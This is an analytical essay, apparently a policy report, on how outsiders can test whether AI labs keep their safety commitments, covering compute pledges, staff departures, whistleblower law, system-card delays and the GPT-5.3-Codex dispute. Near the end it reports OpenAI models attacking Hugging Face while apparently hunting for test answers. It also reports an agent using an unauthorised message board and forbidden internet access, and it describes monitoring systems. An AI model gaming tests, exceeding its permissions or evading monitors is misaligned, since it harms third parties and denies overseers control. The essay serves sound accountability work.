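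In a letter on 22 July 2024, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Their wording was broader than the original pledge, which covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" and was for research on superintelligence alignment. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the pledge.

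Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it did. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he had promised 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety-related research "over multiple years". In his letter, Kwon still based the commitment on the compute that OpenAI "had secured", but he said it was a commitment to AI safety and had always covered work across the company. In a post on 1 August, also reported by NDTV, Altman promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company, without mentioning what had been secured by 2023.

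OpenAI was right that it had not promised the compute to a single team. But its claim that the pledge had always covered safety in general is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which treated work on existing products as a separate effort. In the invented example, if OpenAI was already using four units a year to make its current products safer, the broader definition would let it count 16 units over four years toward the promised 20 without doing any new work. OpenAI had also changed "four years" to "multi-year", which sets no deadline. By Zhu's standard the broader purpose was a material change, but OpenAI presented it as a clarification.

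OpenAI's research plans had also changed. Kahn reported that, after Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach with much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. That may have been a sensible use of chips, but OpenAI could have announced that it was redirecting the computing power it had pledged and explained why, so that people could judge the change.

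### What labs disclose now

Another 20% figure, for safety monitoring, appeared in August 2026. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators that use more compute examine anything suspicious. OpenAI estimated that this takes about 20% of the inference compute used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring.

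This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. If, for example, the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would use only 2% of the company's total. The figure is still useful evidence because it describes a continuing use of compute and specifies what it is a percentage of. In the same post, OpenAI was much vaguer about research, saying only that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's current chief scientist, similarly describes heavy investment in several alignment methods without giving an amount.

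OpenAI can publish more precise figures when it wants to. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company's allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the week after 7 August, when the company found signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The allocation to other classes rose 17.2%. These figures are changes in allocation by model, so they don't show how much compute either group used or for what purpose. But OpenAI also wrote that it was moving "safety and alignment workloads" into its more secure environments first, so it must be able to distinguish those workloads from others, and it could presumably add up the compute they use.

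Figures for staff are also incomplete. In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from model-building to safety and security. That is a substantial number, but judging the scale of the move requires knowing how many people worked in each area before and how long the transfers will last. The Seoul promise to assign staff and resources set no minimum.

Securities filings are potentially a better source, because companies can face legal liability for misleading investors. Anthropic's October 2026 filing describes the company's governance on its cover as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Mowshowitz read the filing closely and published ten takeaways, including $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute. None was an amount for safety, though a commentator's list is only weak evidence of what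 such a long document contains. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to do this, so its filing is unlikely to exaggerate safety spending, and a modest figure there would be fairly credible.

Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and that people expect OpenAI to do so next year. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense but not to separate out safety, so a lab can go public without disclosing how much it spends on safety.

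Records kept by suppliers and investors can fill some gaps. Before Anthropic's filing became public, Cape Fear Advisors described the company in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* using records from the firms it pays for compute and the firms that own part of it. This method can help estimate a lab's total compute, but a cloud provider's accounts will not show how much of it the lab used for safety research. Similarly, a nonprofit tax return from the OpenAI Foundation should list its grants to outside researchers, but it would not show how the company it oversees divides its chips between safety and other work. Researchers could survey labs about this division, but the answers would depend on each lab's definition of safety.

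### What counts as safety

Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute in a year. It uses six on filters that moderate its products, three on security, two on tests for dangerous abilities, eight on training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and one on research into controlling more powerful future systems. Its safety share is 1% if it counts only the last item and 20% if it counts all five. The lab could honestly report either figure, but a reader who saw only the percentage would draw very different conclusions from 1% than from 20%.

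Much of this work also has a commercial purpose. Security prevents thieves from taking a dangerous model and protects the lab's most valuable property. Moderation keeps harmful content away from users and helps a company retain advertisers and business customers. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly as an alignment method, and it was key to making early AI assistants useful. A lab could therefore count the compute for it as safety spending, product development or some of each.

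Automated research makes it harder to measure how much a lab gives to safety work. The Superalignment team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and OpenAI still prioritizes building an automated researcher and working with it on alignment. Such a system could probably also help make models more powerful. If OpenAI counted the whole cost of training the system as alignment research, the company could meet a large safety target with work it had strong commercial reasons to do anyway.

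Sums of money can be just as ambiguous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI will offer AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, first in the United States and later abroad. This could reduce the damage from AI-enabled attacks, including attacks by OpenAI's own models, but it does not make those models less likely to attack. If OpenAI counted free access to its tools at the normal price, the programme could also cost it much less than a billion dollars and win it future customers. A careful tally would list the programme separately from alignment research.

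### Papers, job adverts and grants

Without figures for spending, outsiders can count what safety teams publish, but this can be misleading. The Superalignment team would have looked productive in December 2023, when it published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one. But one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had already held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Published work does not show how much more researchers could have done with the chips they had been promised.

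Paper counts also depend on publication policy. A lab may keep a method secret because it has commercial value or because publication would help people evade the lab's safeguards, so its count could fall even as its effort grew. A lab can also raise its count by splitting one project into several papers. Counts are more useful when the researcher compares one lab with itself over several years, sorts the papers by subject and checks whether the lab has changed what it lets its staff publish. Even then, a paper may appear long after the lab decided how much to spend on it.

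Job adverts can reveal a new area of work before it produces any results. But they show only whom a lab wants to hire, not whether it hired anyone or gave them what they needed. OpenAI's announcement of the Superalignment team invited engineers and scientists to apply, and anyone who joined because of the 20% pledge would have learned of the refused requests only once inside the company. Headcount has the same weakness, because a list of 25 staff doesn't show whether they have enough chips.

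Grants are easier to verify because recipients can confirm that the money arrived. They are good evidence of support for outside research, but a lab can fund universities generously while underfunding its own safety team. Grants are also a poor substitute for access to the newest models and large numbers of chips, which few researchers outside the labs have.

### What a usable disclosure would contain

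A percentage is useful only if readers know which two amounts it compares. Suppose Calder, the invented lab with the panel of outside testers, reported that in 2027 it used six million chip-hours on alignment research out of 150 million in total, or 4%. Readers could compare these figures with the previous year's and see whether the amount had grown even if the share had fallen. Calder would have to convert the hours to those of one standard chip, because a newer chip does much more work in an hour. Otherwise it could give its safety team old chips and report a share that overstated the team's computing power.

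The numerator would need a published definition of alignment research, with separate lines for moderation, security and testing. Work with two purposes could have its own line, so that readers could include or exclude it. If Calder changed a definition, it would have to recalculate earlier years, as companies commonly do when they change how they report their divisions. It would also have to report compute used, not just compute budgeted, since a safety team might be unable to use its allocation. A quarterly breakdown would show whether spending came steadily or mostly at the end. OpenAI already reassesses its compute budget every quarter.

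An accounting firm could check the totals against the lab's usage logs, but it would struggle to judge whether a particular experiment was alignment research, which technical evaluators could do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing results. The assessors study the models, not the compute budget, but people with similar access could inspect a sample of the jobs labelled as alignment and report how many were labelled correctly.

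In July 2027, OpenAI could settle most of the dispute over its 2023 pledge by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it had since used on superintelligence alignment, with outside confirmation of both figures. Rivals could learn little about OpenAI's current capacity from a four-year-old figure, so commercial secrecy would be a weak reason to withhold the first one.

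## Departures, leaks and sworn testimony

Most of what the public knows about the Superalignment team's shortage of chips comes from people who worked at OpenAI. Insiders can describe conduct that never appears in a published document, such as a refused request or a shortened test. But their accounts are hard to check because outsiders can't see what they saw. Some insiders may also be biased because they have fallen out with the company or still own shares in it.

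### How journalists learn what happens inside

Some employees explain their resignations on social media or in newspaper essays. Others talk privately to reporters, who often print a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under their articles. A few pass on memos or contracts, and courts sometimes order people to testify. From weakest to strongest, the evidence ranks roughly as follows:

1. a departure without a stated reason, which shows only that someone left;
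2. a departure with a stated reason, which gives others something to check;
3. anonymous accounts, where the journalist knows who the sources are and can compare several of them, but readers can't judge their motives;
4. leaked documents, which record what people wrote at the time, though the leaker chooses which ones to pass on;
5. testimony under oath, where lying is a crime and the other side's lawyers can ask questions.

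The order is only a guide. A single anonymous source is weaker evidence than a signed statement from someone who witnessed the events. The half-dozen people who told Kahn about the missing chips were more persuasive because they agreed on the main point and Leike supported them under his own name. Sworn testimony can also be wrong, since an honest witness may be badly informed.

### Departures up to 2024

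Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy, left in 2020 and later founded Anthropic with several colleagues. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites a book by the journalist Karen Hao in which the pair describe Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". The accusations are serious, but they concern how Altman treated people, not whether OpenAI kept a safety promise, and they come from the leaders of a rival company.

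Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 was more directly about safety. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his post saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's core priorities. Ilya Sutskever, who had resigned days earlier, expressed confidence that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". The two men may have disagreed, or Sutskever may have been polite. At the time, OpenAI's exit terms penalised criticism, so a friendly farewell was weak evidence of what the person thought.

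Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI and unready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. His doubts predated November 2023, but the removal of three safety-minded directors after Altman's return "sealed the deal".

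OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had left. John Schulman, a co-founder on Goldman's list of people who had left, wrote in his farewell post that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving.

### Disbanded teams

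OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team when Leike left. In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned, and the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team, as The Obsolete Newsletter reported. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's job as working out policies to help both the company and society. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment.

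Disbanding a team is better evidence of a lab's priorities than a resignation, because the lab's leaders make that decision. But it doesn't show that the work has stopped. Kokotajlo said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. To judge whether the work continued, an outsider would need to know whether those people kept their time, chips and freedom to publish.

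Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's head of preparedness had given up the post. It also reported that Brundage had left partly to be free to publish. Aleksander Mądry, who ran preparedness before, had been reassigned earlier, and the article quotes an unnamed former senior employee who called him the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is a strong claim from a single source, and nobody outside the company can test it.

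In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) describes Glaese as his replacement, but Stan reports that Saachi Jain took over his role temporarily while the company looked for a permanent successor.

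Merging the teams could give safety staff more say in how OpenAI builds its models. It also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and objections to it. Not For Private Gain points out that Heidecke announced his departure only days before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He may have known about earlier problems, but he could not have been reacting to the attack, so the timing proves little without a stated reason for his departure.

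### Stated reasons in 2026

Several people who left in 2026 gave reasons specific enough to assess. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said it would label ads and keep them from influencing answers (Tech Brew, 2026). Hitzig feared that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". This was a prediction rather than a report of a broken promise, and researchers can test it by checking whether OpenAI later weakens its advertising rules.

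Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She said publicly that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (NPR, 2026). She objected mainly to the process, and expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". In that reply, the company defended the contract's terms but did not say how carefully it had considered them.

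The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes his letter: "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He wrote that he had seen this in himself and in wider society as well as in the company. Later that month Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The passage doesn't connect the two events, since it names no decision or policy.

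Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left in February, after which half of the founders were gone. Both posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk implied that the choice was his, according to Tech Brew. Neither account mentions safety, so these departures are evidence of upheaval at xAI but little evidence of drift.

Much less public evidence has come from inside Google DeepMind. Some of its current and former employees signed an open letter about AI risks in 2024, but Google's best-known disputes with its own researchers are older and concern a different team. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its work on ethical AI, after she protested the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru. If few people resign publicly from a lab, its staff may be content, have less freedom to speak or expect to gain little by speaking.

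David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October after three and a half years, may be the most relevant witness of 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and supervised the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. He therefore knew what OpenAI had promised and what it told the public about its models.

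In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which in his view "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson could accept that reply and still object, since he criticises the practice of improving safeguards after each failure. Simon interviewed him for NPR a week later in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

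### How much half a team leaving proves

By Kokotajlo's figures, OpenAI lost about 14 of its 30 AGI safety staff, or 47%. He described a steady exodus during 2024, so it is reasonable to assume they left over eight months. If 20% of staff normally leave in a year, about 86% (0.8^(8/12)) would remain after eight months, which means about four departures from a group of 30.

The table gives the expected loss at three assumed rates of turnover. The last column shows the chance of losing 14 or more people if each person decides independently.

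| Yearly turnover | Expected departures in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 1 in 450 million |
| 20% | 4.1 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 1 in 620 |

Colleagues do not decide independently whether to leave, so these odds overstate how unlikely the exodus was without some special cause. Suppose the 30 people formed six groups of five friends, and each group stayed or left together. At 20% yearly turnover, the expected loss would still be about four people, but the chance of losing at least 14 would rise to about 1 in 26. Friends do follow one another out of a company, particularly when their team's leaders have just resigned.

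The count is also uncertain because it comes only from Kokotajlo, a critic who had left four months earlier, and depends on which jobs he regarded as AGI safety. If he counted people who had moved to other teams as losses, fewer than 14 left OpenAI. However, Goldman names ten people who left besides Kokotajlo, and William Saunders, another member of the Superalignment team, had resigned in February. If all twelve were among Kokotajlo's 30, most of the reported loss is confirmed by name.

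Even a confirmed and unusual loss of staff could have causes other than drift. OpenAI's board had fired and rehired Altman a few months before. The company's rising value had made many employees rich enough to quit over smaller disagreements. Rivals were also hiring, and Leike went to Anthropic. Someone who moves to another AI lab probably doesn't object to building powerful AI, but may prefer the new lab's approach to safety, its pay or its staff.

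Departures from a lab in crisis should therefore be compared with departures from labs that went through similar upheaval without drifting. In a hypothetical case where 30% of drifting labs and 10% of steady ones lost half their safety staff after a crisis like this, such a loss would triple the odds of drift, raising a 50% probability to 75%. If steady labs lost staff just as often, the departures would not be evidence of drift, even if losses that large were unlikely under ordinary turnover.

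The reasons employees give for leaving can help reveal drift, because people at a lab that hasn't drifted have less cause to complain about its safety work. Those reasons can also mislead. 爱范儿 quotes readers who mocked Robinson's essay, including one who suggested that anyone leaving an AI company over conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. That information would be useful, though it could make the criticism either more or less credible. A rich employee can afford to criticise, but one who still holds shares may lose money if the criticism is effective.

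### What keeps insiders silent

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

Saunders later described the terms to a Senate committee: "You would lose all the equity you had in the company". His testimony appears in an investigation of whistleblower law by the San Francisco Public Press. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, including some he had signed, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back equity. His signature doesn't prove he had read every clause, but without the documents the public would have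 had only his word against that of former staff. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

The silence of people who left OpenAI before that date was partly bought, so more of them had complaints than made them publicly. The affair also makes Kokotajlo's criticism more credible, because he was willing to give up a great deal for the freedom to make it.

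In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. VentureBeat printed the full text. The signatories asked companies to do four things:

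- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Employees can also lose their jobs. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. He says he had sent the board a memo about weak security after a major incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. *OpenAI #8*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter TheZvi, recounts that before the dismissal OpenAI questioned Aschenbrenner at length about his views on safety and the team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to the dismissal.

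A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) includes both sides' accounts.

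ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' reply, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that their dismissal would discourage others from speaking freely, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. OpenAI began letting in outside assessors, including METR, in November.

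Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces strictly only against its critics. To find out, an outsider would need the policy, a description of what the researchers shared, and some record of how the company treated other employees who shared similar material. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team and left OpenAI in July, made a similar point. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but said the type of information was crucial to judging such a damaging step. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

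### What the law protects now

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives AI lab employees new protection against retaliation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any lab employee can report a violation of the law, including a large lab's failure to follow its own published safety framework or a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken.

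The first of these protections bears directly on drift. Suppose Calder, the invented lab, promises in the framework it publishes under SB 53 to give outside testers thirty days with each model, then gives them nine. SB 53 would protect any Calder employee who reported this to California's attorney general, but not one who told a newspaper, because it covers only reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company. It would not protect the testers either if they were contractors.

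Where a lab made a promise also matters. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, narrower than its Preparedness Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. An employee who reported a breach of a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework might have to rely on the ban on misleading statements.

The bar for reporting a catastrophic danger is high. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also have one of a few causes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI notes that New York's existing law can cover serious danger to even one person.

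The San Francisco Public Press found that lawmakers narrowed the bill in early September 2025, weeks before it passed. Earlier drafts covered contractors, board members and all employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said a narrower law would protect the public while limiting the exposure of trade secrets. But the newspaper goes too far when it says the law doesn't protect people who report problems before harm occurs. LawAI reads the text to mean that a reasonable belief in a catastrophic danger is enough for protection, and that a violation of the law need not have hurt anyone.

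SB 53 lets employees sue if they suffer retaliation, and it shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. The Public Press adds that the law does not mention companies taking back equity, the threat that kept OpenAI's former staff quiet.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief their directors every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure way to raise concerns and must know their rights. New York, Illinois and the European Union also have whistleblower protections for AI workers, according to METR (2026).

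### What Musk v. Altman added

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company over its shift toward profit, and the case went to trial in 2026. The trial produced statements about OpenAI's safety oversight that the company had not volunteered. On 12 May Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

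Kolter's testimony is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's oversight can affect a release. He spoke under oath about events he had taken part in, and a false answer would have been risky because colleagues and company records could have contradicted it. But he had an interest in presenting his committee as effective, and his phrase "sort of formally" leaves some doubt about what the two requests involved. In his testimony, he did not identify the models, explain the reasons for the delays or say how long they lasted.

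It would also help to know how many models the committee reviewed. If it reviewed about as many as the 12 frontier releases that Robinson worked on, it formally delayed one in six. That high a rate would suggest either an active committee or a company that often presented models before they were ready. OpenAI may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that the company could easily accept.

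Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, indicated in his testimony that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. The nonprofit could oversee the company without doing research, but his answer supports the September auditors' doubts about whether Kolter's committee has enough help. A trial is an unreliable way to learn such things, since lawyers ask what will help their side win and may never ask the question that matters most to the public.

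### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, which they described as the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. It draws on legal complaints, social media posts, news reports and open letters. Nolan reported in Fortune that much of the material had already appeared in the press and that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

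The Files are most useful as an index, which lets a reader find a claim and judge it at its original source. A remark that appears in a book, a magazine article and the Files may still rest on a single conversation. For instance, Nolan's article repeats Sutskever's remark that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI", which comes from an article by Hao, whose book is also the source for the Amodeis' accusations. Anyone counting critics should trace each quotation to its source before treating two of them as independent.

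The Files are a collection of concerns, so they are a poor guide to how often OpenAI kept its promises. They also argue for changes in how the company is run, which gives the compilers a reason to stress its failures, though readers can check much of the evidence. The larger limitation is that the Files cover only one company. OpenAI has had a boardroom crisis, a major lawsuit and years of press attention, all of which produce documents. Without an equally thorough collection on Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's record is worse than its rivals' or only better documented.

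## Model releases and incidents checked against the promises

Outsiders can check a lab's promises against a new model release or a security incident even if nobody inside the lab talks. Many commitments take the form "if X happens, we will do Y". Once X has happened, outsiders can check whether the lab did Y, using the wording in force that day. This tests a promise more directly than any other evidence, and a lab that does Y at a real sacrifice has shown more than one that only repeats the promise. In practice, the lab and outsiders often disagree about whether X happened, and the lab usually gets to decide.

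### Late and missing system cards

The simplest checks compare the date a lab released a model with the date it published the promised report. Under the White House commitments of 2023, Google and OpenAI promised to publish a report on each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and, within days, offered the model free to the public. The company said the release was experimental and a card would follow. It published a six-page card 22 days after the release, with little detail on dangerous abilities, and a fuller one on 28 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The White House promise covered public releases and made no exception for experimental ones, so Google's explanation doesn't excuse the delay.

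OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said it did not plan one, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI had a better case than Google because the July 2023 wording it had signed applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, and its own reasoning models were already stronger than GPT-4.1. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published the next day applies to "every frontier model" it plans to release. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, handles unclear cases, so OpenAI itself decides which of its models it has promised to test.

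xAI missed a deadline that left nothing to interpret. It posted a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project noticed when 10 May passed without one. xAI published the framework on 20 August, 102 days late, and in the meantime it released Grok 4.

| Model | Release | First system or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
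| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | none | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | none |

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it released the model, and the card includes a change log. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of failures in its alignment tests could not by itself establish that the model was reliable. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because a misconfiguration had distorted the results, and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. California has required such reports at release since January 2026, so prompt publication is now weaker evidence of a lab's own priorities than it would have been in 2025.

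### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed safeguard

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that this rating required. California's SB 53 had taken effect the month before, so violating the framework could also violate the law.

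The dispute is about one row of a table. OpenAI sets the High threshold at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. The model can do this either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. For a model at that level, the row lists four requirements:

- security controls that meet the High standard;
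- safeguards against misuse before external deployment;
- safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment;
- contributions to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. These are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only if high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out many successive actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the row's risk description, but the requirement itself has no such condition. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of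 Encode answered that, from reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's reading, though OpenAI's has some basis. Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how a harm could plausibly happen, and a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to cause this one. But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would be safe. That suggests OpenAI had to prove the lack of autonomy as part of meeting the requirement, and could not use it to set the requirement aside. OpenAI did make such an argument in the system card, so whether it met the requirement depends largely on how good its evidence was.

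That evidence was limited. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The framework's definitions also overlap, because OpenAI defines long-range autonomy partly by whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without direction. A model that reached High by automating whole hacking operations would therefore come very close to having long-range autonomy, while one that reached High only by finding and exploiting flaws might not. OpenAI's reply is more convincing if GPT-5.3-Codex qualified in the second way.

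The accusation is also hard to verify because the misalignment safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, and outsiders can't see how widely a lab uses its own models. OpenAI's engineers are obvious users of a coding model, but the release alone does not show that they were using it at scale.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something that "some have claimed". OpenAI had not revised the framework by then, so the wording it had called ambiguous was still in force. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, had argued that labs have little excuse for such disputes because SB 53 lets them choose their own safety plan and change it whenever they need to. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to the safeguards column before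 the release.

### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, and the models were apparently looking for answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The decision of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the date testing resumed comes from Not For Private Gain.

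| Date | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Promised | OpenAI undertakes to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. |
| 19 March 2026 | Promised | OpenAI describes how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment. |
| Late May | Noticed | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
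| 27 June | Noticed | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. On-call staff decide that the test need not stop. |
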